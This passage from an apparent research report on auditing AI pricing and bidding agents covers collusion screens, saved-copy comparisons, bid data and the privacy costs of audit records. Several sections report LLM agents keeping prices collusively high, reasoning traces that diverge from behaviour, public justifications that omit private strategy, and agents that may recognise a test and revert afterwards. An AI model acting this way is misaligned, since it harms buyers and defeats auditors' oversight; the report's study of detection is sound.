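An auditor can compute all of these measures without knowing the seller's cost, the demand for its product or the competitive price. They therefore usefully complement the regret test, which can pass an overcharging seller if the auditor overestimates its cost. But a correlation of 0.67 means the measure accounts for only about 45 percent of the variation in the index, too little to judge an individual pair. Part of the correlation also comes from mixing patient and impatient agents. The correlation between the busiest-state count and the index was 0.73 among the most patient agents but almost zero (0.06) among the least patient, which rarely kept prices high.

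A funnel can also appear when prices are low. Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired agents from different training runs. The average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but the busiest state still lay on an average of 89 of a possible 224 return paths. Among these new pairs, the number of return paths through the busiest state was unrelated to the index. A firm that replaced its agent could therefore produce a suspicious graph while charging nearly competitive prices.

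A funnel in a learned graph also may not reflect punishment, because prices often recovered in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's trials with random tables too. Eschenbaum and Meylahn accept that a bottleneck may come from an operational constraint, or from an arbitrary response in a state the agent rarely visited. They offer no cutoff and treat the graph as a screen that picks out cases for investigation but does not prove a breach.

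### A collusive state the measures miss

The three-price market has 101 equilibria, which are pairs of rules where neither seller would gain by changing its rule alone. Eschenbaum and Meylahn class 28 of them as competitive because most states lead to a price of 1.47. But 27 of those 28 also contain a separate collusive state or group of states that the measures don't detect.

For example, suppose each seller charges 1.92 if both charged 1.92 in the last round, and 1.47 otherwise. The state in which both charge 1.92 leads only to itself. The other eight states all lead to both sellers charging 1.47 from then on. The measures cover only the largest connected part of the graph, so they include only these eight competitive states. But if both sellers start at 1.92, they will stay there indefinitely, because a single price cut would end the high prices for good.

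An auditor who has queried the agents knows the price in every state and can list all the end points, including isolated ones. The learned pairs almost never punished a price cut permanently in this way, so the gap may matter little for Q-learning, but a programmer could write such a rule in one line.

### Comparing copies from two dates

An auditor can look for drift by putting the same questions to copies of the agent saved in March and September. Any difference in the answers comes from the agent, because the inputs are identical. The questions can also cover situations that never occurred in the market.

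Suppose both sellers follow the competitive rules from the nine-state example in March and the collusive ones by September. Only two of each agent's nine answers have changed, those for when both sellers last charged 1.47 and when both last charged 1.92. These two changes are enough to raise the market price from 1.47 to 1.92.

If the agents instead adopt the rule with permanent punishment, only one answer changes. The market stays at 1.47 because neither agent will raise its price first, so a log of prices shows no drift. But the comparison shows that the agents would now keep prices at 1.92 if something raised them to that level, for example if managers at both firms overrode their agents in the same round.

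An auditor can also pair one seller's September copy with the other's March copy to see whose change raised prices. In the example, a seller using the collusive rule would alternate between 1.47 and 1.92 against a rival that always charged 1.47, so the lasting increase required both agents to change. This evidence is weaker with learned agents, because high prices may collapse in a mixed pair no matter which agent changed first.

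The comparison is possible only if somebody saved the earlier copy. Harrington points out that the rule an authority tests may be very different from the one that set the suspicious prices a year before. Storage is no obstacle for a simple agent. A Q-learning agent's table of 3,375 entries takes up about 27 kilobytes, so a year of daily copies would need about 10 megabytes.

The auditor must also verify that the saved copy is the one that set prices in the market. The firm could deposit a hash of each version when it goes live. The auditor could then run the copy on inputs from the log and check that it produces the prices the firm charged.

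### Agents that are hard to freeze

A frozen copy of the agent doesn't keep learning. Testing it can show how a Q-learning agent would respond to a rival's price cut today, but the live agent might respond differently after a few more cuts. The auditor could leave learning on during the test, but the agent would then be learning from simulated rivals.

An agent that remembers more also takes more queries to map. The number of states is

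states = prices ^ (sellers × rounds remembered)

With 15 prices and two sellers, remembering a second round raises the number of states from 225 to 50,625. With three sellers and three rounds, there are about 38 billion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn think real agents are unlikely to use so many states, because the agents could not learn from them. An auditor can sample the states, but may then miss the ones in which an agent carries out a punishment.

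A language model with memory is harder still. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested read so much market history, along with their own notes, that nobody could list all the possible inputs. A complete copy would need the full configuration, including the notes, and the recent history. The firm can save most of these, but the model often runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier may withdraw that version. The model's answers also vary, so a state has several possible next states, each with its own probability. Even 100 repeated queries would typically leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on a probability near one half.

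*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes testing agents against a varied set of rivals before they may set prices. The certificate would apply to a fixed prompt template, and added instructions or further training would void it and require a new test. This would make some drift easy to establish. But an agent that writes its own notes changes part of its prompt every round, so it is unclear how a certificate could cover such an agent.

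The same proposal warns that an agent may recognise the test, price competitively, and return to high prices afterwards. It suggests examining the model's internal values for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. An auditor can do this only with access to the weights.

### Reasoning traces

Reading a language model's reasoning seems like the easiest way to find out why it set a price. Lee and Park tested whether the reasoning matches the behaviour. They asked each agent to reason step by step before choosing a price. They ran nine models in a two-seller market and eight of them in a three-seller market, with 300 rounds per run.

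For two sellers, another language model extracted the causes that each agent stated, such as "my competitor's price affects my demand". Lee and Park checked its output on 40 traces and found that 119 of the 137 causal claims it extracted were correct. They then inferred causes from the numbers, mainly by testing whether past values of one quantity helped to predict another. The match score is 1 when the stated and inferred causes agree completely. For three sellers, they used a simpler method that compared the competitors an agent mentioned with those whose prices were linked to its own. The two sets of scores are therefore not on the same scale.

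| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Match score, two sellers | Match score, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model in both markets, and GPT-5 had the highest match score in both. An auditor who started with the agents whose reasoning was least accurate would reach GPT-5 last, although it had the second-highest collusion index. Sonnet and Llama had almost the same match score with two sellers, but Sonnet earned close to monopoly profits while Llama lost money.

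The two-seller index values are probably too high. One of Sonnet's averages is 1.04, which should be impossible because no pair can earn more than a monopolist. Lee and Park's appendix gives competitive and monopoly profits equivalent to 18.3 and 31.6 per 100 buyers, whereas the demand formula gives 22.3 and 33.7. If they used the lower figures to calculate the index, Sonnet's should be about 0.79 and GPT-5's about 0.30, which would leave the ranking the same.

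Sonnet's low match score may also be a poor measure of its honesty. Its agents settled on a price early in Lee and Park's representative run with three sellers. When prices barely move, a statistical test can find few links between them, even if each agent would respond at once to a price cut. Lee and Park also compared how cooperative or competitive each agent sounded with whether it priced above or below its rival, and Sonnet had one of the smallest gaps between what it wrote and how it priced.

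An auditor who reads only the traces may learn what an agent responds to without learning whether it overcharges. The agent could truthfully explain "I will match my competitor's price" whether that price is 1.47 or 1.92. To determine whether the agent overcharges, the auditor also needs the prices and an estimate of the competitive price.

Traces can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the researchers altered the internal values of the DeepSeek model as it wrote, pushing it towards competition or collusion. The collusion index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. Another language model read the traces to estimate the probability that the agents were colluding, and its average estimate stayed between 32 and 34 percent. None of the seven models the researchers tried as judges tracked the change.

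This was a deliberate intervention, and ordinary drift may leave more evidence in the text. When the researchers explicitly told the agents to collude, the judges' ratings of the traces changed clearly. Reading traces may therefore work better for detecting a new instruction than a gradual change in how a model sets prices.

What an auditor learns also depends on which of the agent's texts they read. *Oversight is Not Compliance* compares pricing agents' private notes, their public justifications and a structured form in which they disclose their own conduct. The public justifications sometimes left out strategy that appeared in the notes. The form was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable.

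An auditor who also has a frozen copy of the agent can test the reasoning in a trace. If an agent writes that it is keeping its price at 1.92 to avoid a price war, the auditor can tell the copy that its rival has cut to 1.70 and see whether it retaliates. Lee and Park recommend this kind of test, though they warn that it takes more computing and may fail if the agent detects that it is being tested.

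## How is drift detected in bidding agents?

Bidding agents compete for advertising space, for electricity sales and in financial markets. Unlike shop prices, which any customer can see, their bids go to an auctioneer who may never publish them. To judge whether an agent has drifted, an investigator has to know the auction's rules and obtain losing as well as winning bids.

### How bidding differs from posted pricing

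A sensible bid depends on the auction rule. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the runner-up's. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at 80 cents and faces one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $1. Under the second-price rule, the advertiser's best bid is 80 cents. Under the first-price rule, it is 40 cents if the rival also bids half its value. If the exchange switched from second-price to first-price, the advertiser's agent would therefore halve its bids as a sensible response to the new rule.

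Advertisers' values are private, which causes the same difficulty as unknown costs do with posted prices. If the agent's bid falls from 40 to 35 cents, the advertiser may have lowered its value for the slot to 70 cents, or the agent may be bidding a smaller share of the same value. An outsider can't tell which without a record of the values the advertiser entered.

Losing bids matter because an agent that stops winning disappears from a list of winners. Japanese public buyers and Australia's electricity market publish all bids, but many auctioneers keep the losing ones private. An investigator then depends on the auctioneer for them, and the auctioneer may have an interest in the outcome. A second-price exchange, for example, earns more if it pushes up the runner-up's bid.

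### What a bid screen compares

A bid screen can measure the level of the bids, the gaps between them, and how correlated they remain after the analyst removes the effect of public information. Suppose two builders bid for six road contracts. The analyst uses each job's size, location and material prices to predict a bid (in millions), which is the same for both builders.

| Contract | Predicted bid | Builder A | Builder B | A minus prediction | B minus prediction |
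|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 92 | 93 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | 80 | 79 | 78 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 100 | 101 | 99 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 70 | 68 | 69 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 110 | 111 | 112 | +1 | +2 |
| 6 | 85 | 84 | 84 | −1 | −1 |

Both builders' bids equal the prediction on average, so a test of the average level detects nothing. The gap between them never exceeds about 2 percent. Their bids have a correlation of 0.997, but mainly because both builders bid more for larger jobs. Their residuals, the differences between the bids and the prediction, have a correlation of 0.77. Six contracts are too few for this to be conclusive, since two unrelated bidders would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 7 percent of the time.

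The residual correlation also depends on what the analyst leaves out. If both builders heard that asphalt had become more expensive and the analyst did not, both would bid above the prediction on the same days without coordinating.

Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, cite studies of known cartels that found less aggressive and more strongly correlated bids. They warn that a test based on perfect competition flags bidders that merely make mistakes. They instead assume that competitors' choices are usually close to the best available and occasionally far from it, and test whether the errors fit that pattern. This should suit learning agents, though they tried it only on a simulated pricing game.

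### Missing bids in Japanese public contracts

The best-developed screen for gaps comes from public procurement, where the lowest bid wins. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found that auctions in Japan tended to have surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid. A fuller draft from 2021, *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, describes the data, which cover about 7,100 contracts that 14 municipalities awarded between 2004 and 2018 and about 78,000 that a national ministry awarded between 2001 and 2006.

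For every bid, the researchers calculated

margin = (own bid − lowest rival bid) ÷ reserve price

The reserve price is the most the buyer is willing to pay. If it is 100 and the two lowest bids are 92 and 95, the winner's margin is −0.03 and the runner-up's is +0.03. Close contests should produce many margins near zero, but both datasets had a visible gap there.

An extreme gap is inconsistent with competition because the winners could have asked for more and still won. Costs cannot be negative, so a competing firm must expect that higher bids would reduce its revenue. Otherwise it could raise its bids, take in at least as much money and have no more work to pay for. This gives a limit that holds whatever the firm's costs are:

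wins with bids raised by a fraction r ≤ wins with the original bids ÷ (1 + r)

A firm that wins 200 contracts should therefore win at most 198 with bids 1 percent higher. If it would still win all 200, it is giving up profit. The argument holds on average over many auctions, even if firms have different information about each contract. It assumes that winning one contract doesn't change the cost of the next, and that firms learn their chances from past bids.

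Bids can also be too high. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion before October 2009, firms won 22.6 percent of the time but would have won 66.2 percent with bids 2 percent lower. These averages suggest that cutting bids would have increased expected profit for any firm whose cost was below about 97 percent of its bid. High costs could explain why firms did not cut their bids, but would make it harder to explain why they did not raise them. Chassang and colleagues combined the two tests, assuming markups of at least 2.5 percent, and concluded that competition could account for at most 40 percent of the bids, compared with 87 percent from the test of slightly higher bids alone.

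The screen also responds to a change in behaviour. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms that appear in the national data, the makers of traffic signs, bridges, floodgates and pre-stressed concrete. After the investigations began, the gap disappeared in every group except concrete. The concrete firms had at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. Rounded bids do not explain the gap, because it is much weaker among low bids and vanishes when the researchers repeat the calculation without each auction's lowest bid.

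Pooling all the auctions hides much of the evidence. In the full data, the test of slightly higher bids alone found almost nothing, probably because competitive and uncompetitive auctions were mixed together. Tests of individual firms found more. Competition could not explain all the bids of 18 of the 30 most active bidders in the city data and 24 in the national data. An analyst may select auctions by date, firm or industry, but not by winner, because bidders did not know who would win when they bid.

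Failing the test does not prove collusion, because a firm may have misjudged its rivals. The test also cannot separate tacit collusion from an explicit agreement. Some patterns, such as firms taking turns winning, need another screen because the firms may have different costs at different times. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, therefore look only at auctions with very close bids. If bidders compete, firms that barely won and firms that barely lost should be alike.

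None of this research concerned AI agents, and a learning agent could produce different patterns. Chassang and colleagues point out that random errors tend to fill a gap between bids. An agent that still explores might therefore show no gap even if it has stopped competing. The limit on higher bids also has no exact counterpart in advertising, where the bidders are buyers. Costs cannot fall below zero, but an advertiser's value has no natural maximum. If that value is high enough, it could justify bidding far more than is usually needed to win, in order to avoid even a small risk of losing.

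### Battery bids in Australia

Electricity markets resemble the simulated markets used in collusion research because both have a few sellers that compete repeatedly. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated an electricity market in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* and found that learning agents sometimes kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Real bids are available from Australia, where the market operator runs an auction every five minutes and pays all accepted sellers in a region the same price.

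Large batteries there charge when power is cheap, often at midday, and sell in the evening. Their owners choose goals and limits, and software calculates the bids. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and used public sources to link 42 of them to 11 software providers. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two thirds of the linked capacity.

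In July 2025, partway through the study, the operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. The table shows how closely correlated pairs of batteries were, before and after this change, in when they revised their bids and how high they bid.

| Pair of batteries | Timing of revisions, before | After | Level of bids, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.371 |
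| Same provider, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.178 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.271 | 0.226 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.217 | 0.180 |

Batteries with the same provider began to revise their bids at more similar times. The result for bid levels is less striking. Eschenbaum reports an increase of 0.045 for same-provider batteries in the same region relative to those in different regions, but nearly all of it comes from a fall in the second group.

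The new data also seem to have helped each battery bid better individually. In the rounds that Eschenbaum sampled, a battery could have earned at least $1 more with a different energy bid 21.7 percent of the time before July, but only 8.8 percent of the time afterwards. The season may explain part of this drop, because the comparison is between a three-month period and an eight-month one. Still, a monitor that tested one battery at a time would have recorded an improvement just as batteries with shared software became more synchronised.

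Shared software can make bids move together even if it maximises each owner's profit separately, because all its users rely on the same forecasts. To test for more than this effect, Eschenbaum looked at capacity that batteries had offered just above the market price and therefore had not sold. Eschenbaum used a program that closely reproduces the operator's auction to recalculate the price as if a battery had offered part of that capacity at the market price, and also estimated what the stored energy would have been worth later in the day.

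Suppose that selling more would have earned one owner $100, but would have lowered the price and cost other owners with the same software $125. A battery that bids only for its owner would sell. Holding back makes sense only if the software gives the other owners' profits a weight of at least 0.8:

100 − weight × 125 ≤ 0

In the evening peak, when one provider's software ran roughly 30 to 70 percent of the battery capacity priced near the market price, the estimated weight on other owners' profits was close to 1, meaning the batteries bid as if those profits were their own. Eschenbaum found no such effect below 30 percent. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year.

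The best evidence that the software matters comes from comparing the real group of batteries with 500 artificial groups of batteries from other providers, matched for number and capacity. None of the artificial groups explained the unsold capacity as well as the real one did. A missing cost, such as battery wear, could also explain the unsold capacity, but it would usually have to exceed $11 per megawatt-hour, the largest shift in the estimated value of stored energy in Eschenbaum's checks. For Fluence, however, a cost of $8 would be enough in one range of market shares and about $11 in another, so the paper's conclusion that the required cost always exceeds $11 is too strong. Eschenbaum also had no access to the software and could not see whether a battery changed provider during the study.

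### What an electricity market monitor can check

Australian bidders must fix their price levels by 12:30 p.m. on the day before delivery. They can change the quantity offered at each price until the auction, but for each change they must give a brief, specific and verifiable reason and the time of the event that caused it. If a battery operator cites a new forecast at 17:05, the monitor can check whether the forecast changed then. Most pricing agents don't have to record this much, but bidding software can still cite a real event as the reason for a change it would have made anyway.

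Some monitors compare a seller's offers with its own past offers. New York's grid operator, NYISO, sets reference levels for many generators from the offers it accepted over the previous 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices. If an offer is far above its reference and would substantially raise the market price, the operator can replace it with the reference. This works well against a sudden jump, but it can miss a slow rise, as can any baseline that moves with the agent.

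### Advertising and financial markets

Advertisers seldom know who they are bidding against, so the learning methods described in *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) treat rivals as part of the environment. The agent tries to make its average result approach that of the best fixed policy. A good agent will change its bids if rivals start to bid higher, so an auditor should compare bids made under similar conditions.

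An advertiser cannot tell from its own log whether its rivals have changed in the same way. The exchange can compare all of them, but outside researchers usually cannot, so there is little evidence on drift in real advertising bids.

Trading firms have a similar problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, concludes that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding or following one another. Most studies of the question use simulated markets, and none of those reviewed in the survey recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

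Experimental results also differ on how similarly these agents behave. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models followed the crowd less than human participants and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when the rating was fake. Agents at different firms might therefore act independently until they all read the same report. Regulators that already receive every firm's orders could look for this with existing measures of herding, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applied those measures to live trading by agents.

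### Two deployments of one model

Firms that never share software or data may still build their agents on the same language model. Xu and colleagues measured how similar this makes the agents' bids. They created 60 agents by giving 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each, and had the agents bid in simulated first-price auctions. They then removed the part of each bid that they could predict from the six features of the order that the agents saw, such as its size and urgency.

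Two deployments of the same model had a residual correlation of 0.053 (95 percent interval 0.030 to 0.078) at a temperature of 0.3, which makes answers fairly consistent. For different models, the correlation was 0.0001. The effect depended heavily on the temperature.

| Temperature | Two deployments of one model | 95 percent interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
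| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

Only the result at 0.3 is clearly different from zero, and the effect is small. With a correlation of 0.053, one agent's residual bids account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in the other's. An analyst would need roughly 2,800 shared auctions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size in a single pair. The correlation also varied widely between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17.

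The correlations also depended heavily on which public information Xu and colleagues accounted for. When they removed the effect of only two of the six features, the correlation between deployments of the same model doubled to 0.110, and different models also appeared slightly correlated, at 0.023. An analyst with incomplete data could mistake ordinary responses to the same order for a shared tendency.

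The temperature results suggest an unusual form of drift. A firm might lower its agent's temperature to make the bids more predictable and unknowingly bring them closer to a competitor's. Each firm's average bid could stay the same. Tests of one bidder at a time can miss this coordination, so an auditor also has to compare bidders.

### How similar honest bidders already are

Comparing bidders is difficult if the bids of honest ones already rise and fall together. Xu and colleagues measured this in auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain. Companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. Intermediaries publish the bids. The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 bidders.

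The researchers first removed pairs of bidders known to share an operator. To wrongly flag only 5 percent of the remaining honest pairs, a screen would need a threshold of 0.81. That threshold fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, which may share equipment. If some of those pairs were real competitors, 0.50 is too low. Both thresholds could also be too high, because pairs counted as honest if nobody had linked the two bidders, and some may have coordinated undetected.

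More data does not solve the problem, because the bidders really were similar and a longer record only measured that similarity more precisely. Xu and colleagues tested this on 55 pairs with at least 3,000 auctions in common. When they increased the number of auctions thirtyfold, the correlation that chance alone would exceed 5 percent of the time fell from 0.153 to 0.028. The corresponding threshold for the real pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

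By this standard, the 0.053 that the language models produced would go unnoticed. The comparison is rough, because block builders don't run language models and another market might have a much lower threshold.

The thresholds apply to the level of correlation, but an analyst looking for drift can compare a pair of bidders with its own past. Suppose two bidders had a residual correlation of 0.60 for a year and then 0.75. Neither figure would be flagged in a market with a threshold of 0.81, but about 200 independent auctions from each period would usually be enough to detect the increase. The analyst would also have to know how much the correlation between honest bidders varies from month to month, which Xu and colleagues did not measure.

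### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count a market's independent decision-makers, because lawful shared operation and coordination can look the same in the data. They measure this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. Four bidders with 25 percent each give an index of 0.25. If one operator runs three of them, the index is 0.75² + 0.25², or about 0.63.

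On one day of Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised the concentration index from 0.066, equivalent to a market of about 15 equal bidders, to 0.228, equivalent to four or five. The index is based on shares of leading bids, not auctions won, and a single day may not be typical.

Regulators would need to know who operates each identity, and bids alone don't show this reliably. A rule that grouped pairs of identities with a correlation above 0.80 found 96 percent of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the others. But most pairs in a market don't share an operator, so the wrong matches could easily outnumber the right ones. Grouping by behaviour alone also split one operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels listed separately. The labels are also incomplete, because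 they cover only builders that have won an auction.

Knowing who owns each bidder is also not enough. Eschenbaum's batteries belonged to separate firms, so counting owners would have made them look independent. A regulator would therefore need to know each bidder's software provider, underlying model and data sources, and the date of every change. Trading firms already have to identify their algorithms in reports, but each firm assigns its own identifiers, so two firms with the same supplier may not appear connected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes standards for identifying agents in its list of infrastructure that is still missing.

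Even with this information, regulators would have to decide how much two bidders must share before they count as one. Suppose ten firms of equal size compete and seven use the same language model. The index is 0.10 if regulators count by owner but 0.52 if they count by model, about the same as in a market with two equal bidders. With a residual correlation of 0.053 or less, the second figure would greatly exaggerate the problem. For Eschenbaum's batteries in the evening peak, counting by provider would be much more accurate. The count should therefore depend on how similarly the bidders behave, so regulators would still need to compare their bids.

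A dated count could still reveal changes that a log of software versions would miss. If a new client raised a provider's share of battery capacity from 25 to 35 percent, the market would cross the level at which Eschenbaum found reduced competition, even if nobody had updated the software. The regulator could then examine bids from before and after the client joined.

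## What does monitoring expose, and how much detection survives protection?

To distinguish coordination from the effects of shared software, a regulator needs each bidder's supplier, model, data sources and bids. Records this detailed can harm the customers, workers and firms they describe in different ways. They also harm buyers if sellers can use them to coordinate.

### What the records give away

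A pricing log that includes the agent's inputs may contain a shopper's location, browsing history and purchases. Deleting the shopper's name does little to hide their identity. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of credit-card records for 1.1 million people. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of the people, and knowing the approximate prices, which a pricing auditor can hardly do without, raised the risk of re-identification by another 22 percent on average. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that the timestamps and actions in an incident report about an AI agent could identify the agent's user even if the user's code name reveals nothing.

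Workers appear in the record whenever they start, correct or overrule an agent. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a common logging format for AI tools in hospitals. Each record identifies the software that called the model and, where possible, the clinician who made the request. A hospital could use these records to count how often each doctor ignored the model's advice. A retailer could do the same with its pricing managers, who might then stop overruling the agent even when it is wrong. Investigators need to know that a person intervened, but they seldom need to know who it was.

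Firms want to keep their costs, suppliers and pricing rules secret. A leaked copy of an agent would be valuable to a competitor, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that agents could earn much more by planning against a rival's known policy. Limited access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used queries alone to work out some of a model's properties, extract training data and train imitations.

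Price data can also help sellers coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers bargain. Within a year, prices of the reported grades had risen by 15 to 20 percent. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the published prices had helped the firms avoid competing. AI agents might respond in the same way. The agents that Keppo and colleagues tested charged more when both saw past prices than when only one did, so a public feed that gave past prices to an agent without them might make buyers worse off.

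### Deletion rules and logging rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nannini and colleagues stress that these duties apply alongside those in the AI Act. The Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, so a firm cannot treat this minimum as permission to keep everything.

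An ordinary retailer using a pricing agent faces only one side of this conflict. The AI Act doesn't require the retailer to log the agent's decisions, but the GDPR limits how long it may keep any log that contains personal data. A retailer that wants to keep two years of customer-level records to check for drift has to show that it needs them for that purpose.

Deleting detailed records often leaves enough data to detect slow drift. The retailer could delete individual sales records after six months and keep one row for each day, with the number of sales, average price, average cost and model version. For the agent that raised its price by one cent a month for 23 months, about 700 rows would preserve the whole 23-cent increase. But the retailer could not use those rows to investigate a question that nobody had thought of before the deletion, such as whether the agent charged older customers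 more.

Whether data counts as personal also depends on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. It remains personal data for the firm that holds the key. An outside auditor may therefore have fewer legal duties than the firm that supplied the records.

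### Names in the Consolidated Audit Trail

The longest dispute over such records concerns the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and options on American markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, told the exchanges in 2012 to create it because investigators could not follow an order across the many places where it might trade. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024 and that its initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, compared with a 2016 estimate of about $56 million a year.

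Under the original plan, brokers would report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020. In February 2025 it dropped names, addresses and birth years for most Americans. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued on January 13, extended this to foreign customers and companies and provided for deleting the details already stored.

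Investigators can still follow one customer's orders, because the system works with codes:

1. The broker turns the customer's social security number into a first code and sends it separately from the customer's other data.
2. An isolated part of the CAT turns the first code into a second one, which the broker never learns.
3. The CAT attaches the second code to all of that customer's orders, whichever broker handled them.

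An investigator who needs a name can see which brokers reported the customer and ask one of them.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the change. It argued that the SEC built the database partly to identify wrongdoers quickly and that removing names would defeat this purpose. It added that customers would gain little, since hackers can steal the same details from banks and brokers. FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, replied that it can oversee the market without a central store of names and can get a name when it needs one.

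FINRA has the better argument for most investigations. Brokers have ten business days to answer under the existing request system, and that delay hardly matters in an inquiry into months of trading. It matters more when someone is manipulating a market that day. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, also warned that the change would lead investigators to send more requests through the older system, whose files contain unencrypted social security numbers. The SEC has urged the exchanges to work with brokers on a replacement.

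The codes remained in dispute after names were removed. The Forum noted that there are only a billion possible social security numbers, so a computer could convert all of them and match the results with the first codes. It asked that those codes be deleted after use. The exchanges answered that without them the system could not recognise a returning customer, and the SEC let the exchanges keep them in the isolated database. SIFMA, a trade association for banks and brokers, pointed out that once a regulator has linked a code to a person, it can follow that person's trades indefinitely, including those unrelated to the original inquiry. The New York Stock Exchange's claim that the codes "pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk" is hard to reconcile with either objection.

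The SEC's own security became part of the dispute over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in July 2026, when its inspector general was investigating leaked case files. The American Securities Association cited the leak as proof that stored personal data is a continuing risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). On November 20 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Firms would report substantially the same trading data, still without names. The public can comment until January 25, 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

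An authority that monitors pricing agents could copy the main feature of this system. To detect drift, it needs each agent to keep the same code every day, but it doesn't need to know who the customers are.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The other dispute began in a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers and authors brought against OpenAI in a federal court in New York, partly over whether ChatGPT reproduces their work. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or business customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

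The publishers argued that nobody can recover deleted evidence, and that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be especially likely to delete their conversations. OpenAI replied that the order made it break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Both arguments are sound, and they explain why the order was so broad. Until the two sides agreed on a sample, the court had no way to know which conversations were relevant to the case.

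The duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after the parties reached an agreement. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The dispute then moved to how many conversations the publishers could read. They had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's proposed sample of 20 million, dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the case.

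OpenAI estimated that at most 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. But the publishers needed the others to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles, and a keyword search can miss copying that nobody anticipated. A larger sample is also more likely to include rare events. If one conversation in a million reproduces an article, a sample of 20 million should contain about 20 cases, while a sample of 200,000 would probably contain none.

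In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. She reasoned that even conversations that contained no copying could be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence, and that removing those details and restricting access by court order would protect users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. The copyright suits were still pending in November 2026.

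Redaction software can still miss identifying details because people often describe themselves in what they write. It can delete a name and a phone number but overlook a sentence about a rare illness and a small employer. A log of prices contains less of this, but the reasoning traces and customer messages that a language-model agent handles may contain plenty.

### Testing records without handing them over

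Auditors and firms can choose from several protections, each of which leaves something exposed.

| Protection | How it works | What stays exposed |
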